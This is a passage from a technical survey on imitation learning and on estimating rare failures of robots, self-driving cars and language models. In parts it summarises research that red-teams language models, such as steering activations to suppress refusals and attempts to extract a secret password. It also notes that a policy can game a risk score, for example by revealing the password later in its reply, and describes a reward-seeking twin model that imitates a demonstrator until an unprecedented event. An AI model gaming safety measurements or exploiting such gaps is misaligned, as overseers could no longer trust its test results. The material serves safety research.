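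These experiments also reweight behaviour cloning, which uses only the states in the demonstrations. If a careful driver never enters a closed crossing, the data contain no such step to score, and the weights can only make the learner copy the approach and the braking more exactly. GAIL's training includes the learner's own step onto the tracks, but gives it little weight. SCRIM also can't supply a recovery that no demonstrator performed, such as regaining control after a slip, because the data contain no example of it to weight.

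### Disturbing the demonstrator

Demonstrations include recoveries if something pushes the demonstrator off course during recording. *DART* (2017) did this with random noise. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) pushes the robot towards danger instead. For every state, it computes how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it steers as well as possible against the worst disturbance. During each demonstration, it pushes the robot in the direction that lowers this distance fastest, by a random amount up to a limit. It records the action the demonstrator intended, without the push, so that the learner copies only the recovery.

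For a simulated wheeled robot, raising the limit on the push from 0.2 to 0.6 lowered the collision rate from 19% to 7%. Random noise didn't improve safety. Performance on the safe trips worsened by about 6% because more of the data came from awkward positions. In a test with a small quadcopter and a human pilot, ordinary cloning crashed on 11 of 20 flights and SAFE-GIL on none.

Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, extended the method to more complex robots by finding the pushes through simulated trial runs. On a real quadcopter, 9 of 12 flights were safe, compared with 3 of 12 for ordinary cloning. They also compared the method with GAIL on a simulated four-legged robot. With few demonstrations, GAIL avoided obstacles but often missed the goal. With more, it imitated the demonstrator's direct routes through the clutter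 better but collided more often, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the lack of an explicit collision penalty.

Theory gives a reason to change the data as well as the weights. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) discuss systems in which small errors grow unless the controller corrects them. In the worst case, the errors of any algorithm that learns only from undisturbed demonstrations grow exponentially with the length of the task. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing undisturbed demonstrations with ones recorded under random noise.

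This can be consistent with SAFE-GIL's finding that random noise doesn't help, because the two studies measure different things. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues measure distance from the demonstrator's path and cap the squared error at 1 per step, so a crash counts no more than any other large deviation. Random noise can teach a robot to return to its path without often pushing it towards an obstacle.

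Disturbed demonstrations suit behaviour cloning better than occupancy matching. A cloned policy copies what the demonstrator does near an obstacle, whereas a learner that matched the occupancy measure of the disturbed runs would also copy how often they came near one. The designer must also know in advance which states count as failures, and the demonstrator must be able to recover from the pushes. In SAFE-GIL's tests, pushes above a certain strength led to states that were too risky for recovery. Pushing a real car towards a closed level crossing would be too dangerous, so demonstrations of recovery there would have to come from a simulator.

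## Simulated humanoids and cars: estimating how often a policy fails

Whichever method produces a policy, a developer still has to find out how often it fails. The simplest way is to run the policy many times and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. Like an imitation loss, the result is an average, and it usually misses a sufficiently rare event. In the level crossing example, it took 2,995 clean trips to be confident that a learner runs the crossing less often than once in 1,000 trips. Measuring a failure rate takes many more runs than setting an upper limit on it.

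### How many runs plain testing needs

Plain testing is the simplest form of *Monte Carlo estimation*, which means estimating a quantity from random samples. Score each run 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it doesn't. If the true failure probability is p, the variance of one score is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. Dividing the square root of the result by p gives the relative error already used for the level crossing:

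relative error = √( p(1 − p)/n ) / p = √( (1 − p)/(np) )

Solving for n gives n = (1 − p)/(p · error²). For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and a relative error of 10%,

n = 0.99999 / (0.00001 × 0.01) ≈ 10 million runs

If a policy fails once in 100,000 runs, ten million runs contain about 100 failures. Estimating a failure rate with 10% precision takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, note that failure rates in safety-critical systems can be as low as 1 in a billion. At that rate, observing 100 failures would take about 100 billion runs.

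With too few runs, the estimate is again usually exactly zero. If a policy fails in 1 of every 100,000 runs on average, even a test of 100,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no failures.

### Counting miles on real roads

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly that of American drivers at the time. A car with this rate has a 5% chance of driving m miles without a death when

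m = 100 million × ln(20) / 1.09 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Some other comparisons in the RAND report require hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

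By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the 275 million required. But that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. Developers also keep changing the software, so the newest version has driven only some of those miles.

Less serious crashes are much easier to measure because they are more common. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, enough for a relative error of roughly 12%, so chance can't explain the gap. Waymo (2026) also estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries over 270 million miles. But at the rate in the RAND calculation, human drivers would average only about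 half a death over the study's 50 million miles, so even a record of zero deaths would be weak evidence that Waymo's fatality rate is lower.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, objects that nobody develops a vehicle without many other precautions. It proposes asking instead how much the miles add to the evidence from before the car went on the road. Much of that evidence comes from simulators, where a developer can choose which situations to test.

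### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes failures common in the test and then corrects for it. The program draws situations from a *proposal* distribution q, in which dangerous ones are more common than in the real distribution p. It then multiplies each result by a weight, p/q, which is how common the situation is in reality divided by how common it is in the test.

Suppose that a simulated car crashes only on ice or when the sun is low, and that each condition occurs on 1 trip in 1,000.

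| Condition | Share of real trips | Chance of a crash | Share of test trips | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Low sun | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Anything else | 0.998 | 0 | 0 | – |

The true crash rate is 2 × 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. Out of 10,000 test trips, about 25 end in a crash on ice and 25 in a crash in low sun. The estimate is then

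50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00001

which is correct. A relative error of 10% takes about 20,000 trips this way, compared with 10 million for plain testing.

Now suppose that the designer thinks only of ice. Half of the test trips have ice, and as a precaution the program draws the other half from the real distribution. Low sun then occurs on only about 5 of the 10,000 test trips, with a weight of 0.001/0.0005 = 2. In 97.5% of such tests, none of those trips ends in a crash. The test still contains about 25 crashes on ice, and the estimate is

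25 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.000005

with a standard error of 0.000001. That is half the true rate, and the 95% confidence interval, from 0.000003 to 0.000007, excludes the true value. In the other 2.5% of tests, a single crash in low sun adds 2/10,000 to the estimate, which makes it about 20 times too high. The method is correct on average, as the theory promises, but almost every individual test gives a confident underestimate. Without the precaution, low sun never comes up and every test has this error.

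*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the problem under-coverage and describes it for language models, where an estimate can collapse even when the proposal makes failures more frequent. A test that produces many failures may therefore still miss the most important ones.

The ideal proposal contains only runs that fail, in the same proportions as in reality. Every run then has the same weight, the failure rate itself, so one run would be enough. Building this proposal requires already knowing where all the failures are, but most practical methods try to approximate it.

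### Splitting a rare event into stages

A second classical method divides the path to a failure into steps that are each fairly common. Suppose that a simulated car gets within 4 metres of another vehicle on one trip in ten, that one in ten of those trips continues to within 2 metres, one in ten of those to within 1 metre, one in ten of those to within half a metre, and one in ten of those to a collision. The collision rate is

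0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

The program runs a batch of trips and saves the state of the simulator whenever the car gets within 4 metres. It starts the next batch from copies of those states, with new random events, and counts how many runs get within 2 metres, and so on. With n runs per stage, each of the five estimates has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1n) = 9/n. If the errors are independent, the squared errors add up to 45/n. A total relative error of 10% therefore takes 4,500 runs per stage, or 22,500 in all. Runs copied from the same state share a history, so the real number would be higher.

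*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines stages with a proposal distribution that adapts from one stage to the next. In numerical examples, the method accurately estimated failure probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

Stages require a measure of how close a run is to failing. Physical distance is again a poor measure at a level crossing, because cars that stop safely also get close to the tracks.

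### Learning to predict failures from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how well plain testing works on trained policies and tried a learned proposal. One type of policy controlled a simulated humanoid that had to keep standing from a random starting pose. The humanoid failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. The other drove a simulated car around a randomly shaped track and failed if it hit a wall. Both policies were trained by reinforcement learning, but half of each training batch for the humanoid came from demonstrations, which helped cut its failure rate to about a quarter.

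They trained five agents for each task. The median humanoid fell once in 110,000 runs, and the median car crashed once in 1,000. Training a humanoid took up to 300,000 runs, and testing the median one for 300,000 runs would still have had a 6.5% chance of finding no fall. Most developers test for much less time than they train.

Plain testing was even less useful for choosing between policies. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training and looked for the most reliable one. 36 of the 50 never fell during the plain test, so it gave no way to choose among them. The last version wasn't a safe choice either, because reliability went up and down during training.

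Their alternative is a *failure predictor*, a neural network that takes a starting situation and estimates the probability that the agent will fail from there. Training it requires examples of failure, but 300,000 runs of the finished humanoid would contain about three falls. They therefore used existing records from the agent's own training, which required no extra runs. Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, as did versions with random noise added to their actions to make them explore.

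This works if the same situations are difficult for weak and strong agents. Suppose the probability of failure is the difficulty of the start multiplied by the weakness of the agent. An agent that fails 100 times as often then gives 100 times as many examples of difficult starts. The predictor's estimate of the finished agent's weakness may be badly wrong, but this error multiplies all its predictions by the same factor. The ranking of the starts and the proportions in which the program tests them therefore stay the same.

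To search for a failure, the program draws thousands of random starts, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. To estimate the failure rate, it uses importance sampling. It accepts each random start with probability √f, where f is the predicted risk, and weights any failure in proportion to 1/√f. A start with 100 times the predicted risk of another is therefore 10 times as likely to be tested. Using the square root minimises the variance of the estimate when the result of a run also depends on chance.

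| | Car, random starts | Car, predictor | Humanoid, random starts | Humanoid, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs needed to find one failure (median agent) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Runs needed to estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

With the median agent, finding a failure took 198 times fewer runs for the car and about 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The humanoid search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The savings in estimating the failure rate were much smaller, about 14-fold for the car and 34-fold for the humanoid, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search only has to find one failure.

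A simpler method reran agents from the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It often beat random testing on the humanoid, but one agent had learned to handle all of those conditions and still fell from others. A company that tests its cars only on past accidents could miss failures in the same way.

The estimates agreed with very long plain tests (20 million runs for the humanoid), so the predictor can't have missed any common type of failure. But Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underrates some starts, a test of limited length will often underestimate the risk. They suggest running a plain test alongside it and using the plain estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't protect against failures too rare for the plain test to find. If the finished agent fails in a way that weaker agents never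 did, the predictor has no examples of that failure.

### An adversary that controls chance

Uesato and colleagues choose only how a run starts, whereas many accidents develop over several steps, such as a series of sensor errors or a pedestrian who keeps changing direction. Corso and colleagues therefore treat the test as a game. The policy under test becomes part of the environment, and an adversary controls whatever was random, such as gusts of wind. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance x with probability q(x | s), where reality would produce it with probability p(x | s). The weight of a run is the product over its steps:

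weight = Πₜ p(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

SCRIM's adversary also disturbs a robot at every step, but it doesn't need these weights because it only scores states.

When runs are long, the product can become so large for a single run that it dominates the estimate. If the ratios in one run are twice as large as those in another at each of 20 steps, its weight is about a million times larger.

The adversary uses reinforcement learning to approximate the ideal proposal. Real failures are too rare to learn from at first, so the program starts by counting the worst runs in each batch as failures and gradually makes the criterion for failure stricter, much as splitting does.

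The test used a controller that balances a pendulum for 20 steps while random pushes disturb it. With pushes of any size, the controller fails about once in 51,000 runs. The table gives the average error, over ten trials, of failure-rate estimates based on 50,000 runs.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Plain testing | 103% |
| One adversary | 51% |
| Two adversaries | 10% |

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. A single adversary tended to learn only one direction, and its estimates were on average 51% too low. The standard deviation between trials was 2 percentage points, so repeating the test would have given nearly the same wrong number. With two adversaries, each specialised in one direction and the bias almost disappeared. On a real system, the designer wouldn't know how many adversaries to use. In early trials, the method also failed when the adversary had to control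 many quantities at once.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods are better at generating varied failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a diffusion model to produce sensor errors that lead to crashes. Up to 21% of its samples led to crashes, and they covered about 80% of the range of failures found by plain testing. The failures it missed were very rare and involved unusual sideways movement.

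Most earlier tests used simple driving programs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck, and random errors affect where the truck perceives the car to be. The truck never hit the car in 2,000 plain runs, which took 26 hours, whereas a simple academic driving program crashed in 40% of its plain runs.

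They then trained two targeted methods on 1,000 runs each. The first used reinforcement learning to search for likely errors that cause a collision, and it caused collisions in about 95% of 300 further runs. But these collisions followed a similar pattern, and the errors were much less likely than those from the second method, a diffusion model. The diffusion model caused nine collisions in 300 runs. Four were unavoidable even with the truck braking as hard as it could, so the planner was responsible for the other five.

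These findings are valuable to an engineer, but they don't give a failure rate. The 2,000 clean runs rule out only rates above about 1 in 670, at 95% confidence. Warner and colleagues also assumed the largest sensor errors that a specification would allow instead of measuring real ones, so the truck's real sensors should do no worse.

Researchers now use similar methods on language models, which first learn by imitating human text. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build a proposal by shifting a model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A language model computes the probability of every answer it gives, so the importance weights are easy to calculate. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities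 of around 1 in 10,000.

A model can look much safer when it is tested with one answer per request than with many. When Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 answers to each, 74% got at least one. Rewording a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Estimates were compared with plain sampling only for requests that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so the comparison doesn't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are below 1 in 100 billion.

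Any estimated failure rate also depends on how common each situation is assumed to be. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models use extreme amounts of computing resources, and found that the estimates varied substantially with the assumed distribution of prompts. Estimating a failure rate in a driving simulator likewise requires choosing how often the roads are icy.

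### Extrapolating from small tests

Importance sampling requires failures to happen during the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous. Another option is to measure how close the policy comes to failing in ordinary tests and extrapolate to estimate how often it fails.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of curve, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The method has four steps:

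1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model's answer contains the harmful behaviour, even if no sampled answer has contained it.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the riskiest of n prompts in deployment.

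A straight line means that log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure, even though the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is forecast to fail a tenth of the time.

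Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

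In most of these tests, "harmful behaviour" meant one specific sentence, because calculating its probability takes little computation. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer, and used the results from 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were reliable, but the remaining set was only a little over twice as large as the one used to make them.

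A later test on real prompts had worse results. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages to a chatbot that were marked as toxic, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Their main explanation resembles the ice and low sun example. If one prompt in 100 million is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts probably contains none, while a deployment of ten billion contains about 100. The line is then based only on ordinary prompts, and however it is drawn, it can't account for a kind of prompt the test didn't include. Similarly, measuring how close a car comes to others on the motorway doesn't let us forecast what it does at a closed level crossing.

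### Training on the estimate

A developer can use estimated failure rates to choose between finished policies. When Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to select from the 50 humanoids, the chosen version was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by plain testing. A developer can also add difficult situations back into training. When the researchers manually added tracks with sharper turns to the simulated car's training, its failure rate fell by a factor of about 20.

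The most direct option is to add a penalty to the imitation loss, equal to the estimated failure rate multiplied by the cost of a failure. Suppose that in the level crossing example the barriers are down on 1 trip in 50, and that learner A drives through on 5% of those trips. A simulator can lower the barriers on every trip and give each failure a weight of 1/50. About 1,900 trips are then enough to estimate A's rate to within 10%, instead of 100,000. The penalty is

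0.05 × (1/50) × 1,000,000 = 1,000 per trip

which is A's true extra cost. Without the weights the penalty would be 50,000, and the learner might give up far too much elsewhere to avoid it.

Training lowers this penalty if the learner fails less often, but also if it fails in conditions the proposal doesn't cover. Suppose training removes all crashes on ice but makes the car rely more on its camera, which doubles the crashes in low sun. The true rate is still 1 in 100,000, but the test that looked mainly for ice gives an estimate of zero about 95% of the time. The proposal also becomes outdated as the policy changes, so the developer has to keep updating it from fewer and fewer failures.

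Schwarzer and Niekum trained against an estimator by using the error of the extreme value forecast as a training loss, although they wanted an accurate forecast rather than a low failure rate. In one task, a language model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. Without a safeguard, and with a fixed split between test and deployment prompts, the squared forecast error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33. The forecast improved because the model became riskier, with its highest probability of revealing the password rising from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

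The main safeguard ignores any part of the training signal that would raise a prompt's risk score. With this safeguard, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a gridworld with rare traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, and the worst result also improved.

A policy can also improve its risk score without becoming safer. In the password task, the score covered only the first word fragment of the reply, so a model could have lowered it by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking a trained model with measurements not used in training. They sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model in a harder version of the task. Before training, 388 of them revealed the password, 170 of those only after the first fragment. After training, none did, which puts the leak rate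 below about 1 in 2,700 replies at 95% confidence.

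## An imitator that asks when it is unsure

A test can only measure failures in the situations it includes, and demonstrations can only show what the demonstrator does in the situations that were recorded. If no recording includes a flooded road, reweighting the recordings won't show the learner what the demonstrator does on one. When the learner reaches a flooded road, it can guess or ask the demonstrator.

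### What a learner can't find out by watching

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, prove how much reward a learner can lose by guessing. Their proof uses an artificial task with H steps, and the learner gets N demonstrations of it. One state comes up most of the time, and many rare states each come up with probability 1/(N + 1). In every state one action is right. Taking it earns a reward of 1, and the task then draws the next state at random. Any other action sends the learner to a bad state, where it earns nothing and stays until the end. The right action varies between states and steps without any pattern, so seeing it in one state or step doesn't help the learner predict it in another.

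The chance that a given rare state doesn't appear at a given step in any of the N demonstrations is

(1 − 1/(N + 1))^N ≈ 0.37

Suppose there are 10,000 demonstrations, 100 rare states, 100 steps and two actions. The learner reaches a state that no demonstration covers on 100 × 0.0001 × 0.37 = 0.37% of steps, and guesses wrong half the time. About 17% of its trips end in the bad state, and it loses about 9 of the 100 available points on average, even though the demonstrations contain a million correct actions.

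In general, with S states, the worst-case loss grows as S · H²/N, up to the maximum of H. One factor of H arises because every step is a chance to go wrong, and the other because a mistake ruins all the remaining steps. Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. No other method that learns from the same recordings can improve on this worst-case rate by more than a constant factor.

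In the proof, the hazards become rarer as the number of demonstrations grows. If their frequency is fixed, more demonstrations help. A perfect simulator also helps, but it doesn't show which action the demonstrator would choose. In a second task, where each trip stays in one state, the loss is still at least on the order of S · H/N.

Asking questions during training doesn't change the first result. If the learner follows the demonstrator's advice throughout N practice runs, it gets N ordinary demonstrations, and if it ignores the advice, it reaches the bad state and learns nothing more. DAgger, which relies on such questions, therefore can't beat behaviour cloning in the worst case. But Rajaraman and colleagues assume that the questions stop when training does. If the learner in the example could still ask afterwards, it would ask about once every three trips at first and would never reach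 the bad state.

### Copying luck, and small errors that grow

Another problem with occupancy matching is that, when data is limited, it copies chance outcomes in the demonstrations. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a separate two-state task. The demonstrator always takes the same action at the first step, which leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, and the trip stays there. In 100 demonstrations, 55 might end in the bad state by chance. Behaviour cloning ignores this imbalance and copies the action. A learner that matches occupancy can get closer to 55% by sometimes choosing the wrong action, which creates a mismatch at the first step but improves the match at every later step.

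The resulting loss is on the order of H/√N, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. The effect can be large for rare accidents. If a driver has an accident once in 1,000 trips, and one of 100 recorded trips includes an accident, a matching learner is trained toward an accident rate ten times too high.

Swamy and colleagues' remedy, *replay estimation*, runs a cloned policy many times in a simulator to smooth out the chance variation. It uses these runs only while they stay in states where the demonstrator's action is known with confidence. Elsewhere it uses the raw recordings, so it can't fill in a missing state either.

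Continuous actions cause another difficulty. A learner can copy "left" or "right" exactly, but it will always get a steering angle slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct tasks in which a learner can get its average error on the demonstrator's states down to a small ε, yet its error when it acts alone is at least on the order of

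1.05^H · ε

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

This is surprising because the tasks are stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies out quickly both when nobody steers and when the demonstrator does. The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own demonstrator, whose steering is stable in that world but unstable in the other. The learner can't determine from the recordings which world it is in. In an experiment on such a task, doing nothing eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

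The result applies to any method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth policy whose randomness doesn't depend on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to reduce the growth of errors. The learner can commit to several actions at a time or use a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, or the demonstrator can provide more varied data. These changes don't provide the right action at a hazard the learner has never seen.

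### Acting on the lowest plausible probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design an imitator that never stops being able to ask. It has one endless run and no practice, so it can't afford to learn from a disaster. It starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each of which gives the probability of every action after any history, and a starting weight for each model. At every step it does the following:

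1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using only actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to choose.

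Suppose a car approaches a level crossing where the lights are flashing but the barriers are still up. The imitator has two remaining models of the driver, with equal weights.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Slow down | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Drive on | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Ask | – | – | 0.30 | – |

An imitator that averaged the models would drive on 5% of the time. The conservative imitator never drives on unless the driver tells it to. It stops with probability 0.60, slows down with probability 0.10 and asks the driver with probability 0.30. If model 1 is correct, she never answers "drive on", so the car never drives on. Counting her answers, it stops with probability 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.87 and slows down with probability 0.13.

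Her answers also change the weights. If she says "stop", the weights become 0.6 and 0.4. With α = 0.01, twelve such answers in a row would eliminate model 2, and the imitator would then act alone in this situation. A single "drive on" would eliminate model 1.

### A bound on every unlikely event

As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The demonstrator's answers can add to an action's total probability, but if the imitator asks with probability θ, that total is at most (1 + θ) times the action's probability if the demonstrator acted alone. In the example, the probability of slowing down reaches this limit, since 0.13 = 1.3 × 0.10.

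Multiplying these factors over t steps gives a limit on the probability of any particular sequence of actions and observations:

P(sequence with imitator) ≤ (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂) … (1 + θₜ) · P(sequence with demonstrator)

A bad event is a set of such sequences. The limit applies to each sequence separately and therefore to any set of them, including accidents nobody has imagined, so there is no need to specify a cost function or a feature.

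The drawback of this generality is that the imitator asks more questions. It has no information about harm, so it asks as readily when its models disagree about two equally safe lanes as when they disagree about the crossing.

The final theorem turns this into a bound that doesn't depend on how often the imitator happens to ask. Let p be the probability that the event happens within t steps when the demonstrator acts throughout, w the starting weight of the true model, and A the number of actions. Define

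s = A · (24/w + 12) / α³

x = t² · s / (27p)

Then the probability that the event happens under the imitator, while the true model is always among those kept, is at most

t² · s / ( log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3)) )³

With probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator keeps the true model throughout. The theorem assumes that neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action.

The bound falls to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. In the two-model example, with w = 0.5, α = 0.01 and three actions, s is 180 million. For a trip of 100 steps, the bound drops below 1 only when p is below about e^(−12,000), which has more than 5,000 zeros after the decimal point. So the theorem gives no useful limit even for an event that the demonstrator causes once in a trillion trips.

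The guarantee is much stronger for things the demonstrator never does. If she never drives onto a closed crossing, p is zero, and the imitator never does it either as long as it keeps the true model. Learner A had this kind of fault, which was too rare to affect its occupancy score. With α = 0.01, the imitator has up to a 2% chance of discarding the true model at some point. Lowering α to 0.0000005 reduces that limit to one in a million, but the imitator then keeps doubtful models for longer and asks more questions.

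Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, over all time, is at most s. The imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often. Here too the constants are huge. In the two-model example, this bound alone would allow the imitator to ask at every one of the first 180 million steps. They call the dependence on w a weakness and suggest letting the demonstrator act alone for a while at the start, which usually raises the weight of the true model.

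### Three fussy clients

A small simulation suggests that the imitator asks far less often than the theory allows. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and uses four yes-or-no features, such as whether a restaurant has a Michelin star, to describe suitable restaurants for three clients. For each client and feature, the demonstrator answers "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the demonstrator.

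A client leaves if the recommendations become 100 times more likely under some other set of preferences than under the client's own. A client who always wants a star leaves after a single missing star. When the demonstrator makes all the choices, clients hardly ever leave.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps, with a standard deviation of 53 over 20 runs. No client left in any run. After 1,000 steps of one run, the models the imitator was still considering gave one recommendation for the second client probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, so it used the lowest, 0.11.

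The theoretical limit on the sum of the cubed asking probabilities in this task is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is uninformative because the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The imitator's 487 questions are only 1.5% of the steps, but a client needs a recommendation on just three steps in eight, so the imitator asked on about 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations. Although none of the sixty clients had a loss, the loss rate could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. The true demonstrator was also on the list by construction, among models that differ in only twelve simple numbers.

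### What the guarantee depends on

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that having the true demonstrator on the list is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person is always somewhat wrong. This is dangerous if all the models are wrong in the same way. Suppose every model on the list reacts to barriers but not to flashing lights. If the lights are flashing while the barriers are raised, all the models give "drive on" a probability of 1, so the imitator drives on without asking. Disagreement between models is useful only if at least one of them allows for the right behaviour. The paper suggests that a good approximation of the demonstrator might be enough, but this is a conjecture.

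The demonstrator must also be available at every step and answer before the situation changes. This works for restaurant recommendations, but if a remote operator needs five seconds to take over a car moving at 25 metres per second, the car covers 125 metres in that time and could already be past the crossing. The car would have to ask earlier or slow down while it waits, and the demonstrator might not have chosen to slow down.

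The demonstrator must also be safe, because the bound only compares the imitator with her. If she drives through closed crossings, the imitator may do the same. The assumption that her behaviour doesn't depend on who is in control can also fail in practice. If the car rarely asks for help, a safety driver's attention may drift, and she will then behave differently from how she did when the car learned from her.

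Finally, in theory the list could contain every program that runs in linear time, but it would then be too long to compute with. Continuous actions can also make the imitator ask needlessly. If one model steers at exactly 3.0 degrees and another at exactly 3.1, no angle has a positive probability under both, so the imitator asks every time even though the difference is harmless. A practical version would need to treat nearby angles as the same action.

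### Limiting another agent to what the demonstrator might do

In their 2024 paper on the limits of a small KL divergence, Cohen and colleagues propose the conservative imitator as a remedy. They consider an agent that seeks reward while staying close to an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages its models of the demonstrator. For each of these models, the imitator also includes a second model that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and maximises reward from then on. No demonstration from before the event can distinguish the two.

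If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, the twin keeps about a millionth of the original's weight. The agent can then copy the twin after the event with a total KL divergence of about log(1,000,000), or 14, however many demonstrations came before. New events also keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

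As long as the true model is among those kept, taking the lowest probability instead of the average ensures that the imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the true model does. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has a probability of zero, and any agent that might take it has an infinite KL divergence from the imitator. An agent within a divergence b of the conservative imitator is also within b of the true demonstrator. The paper describes this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

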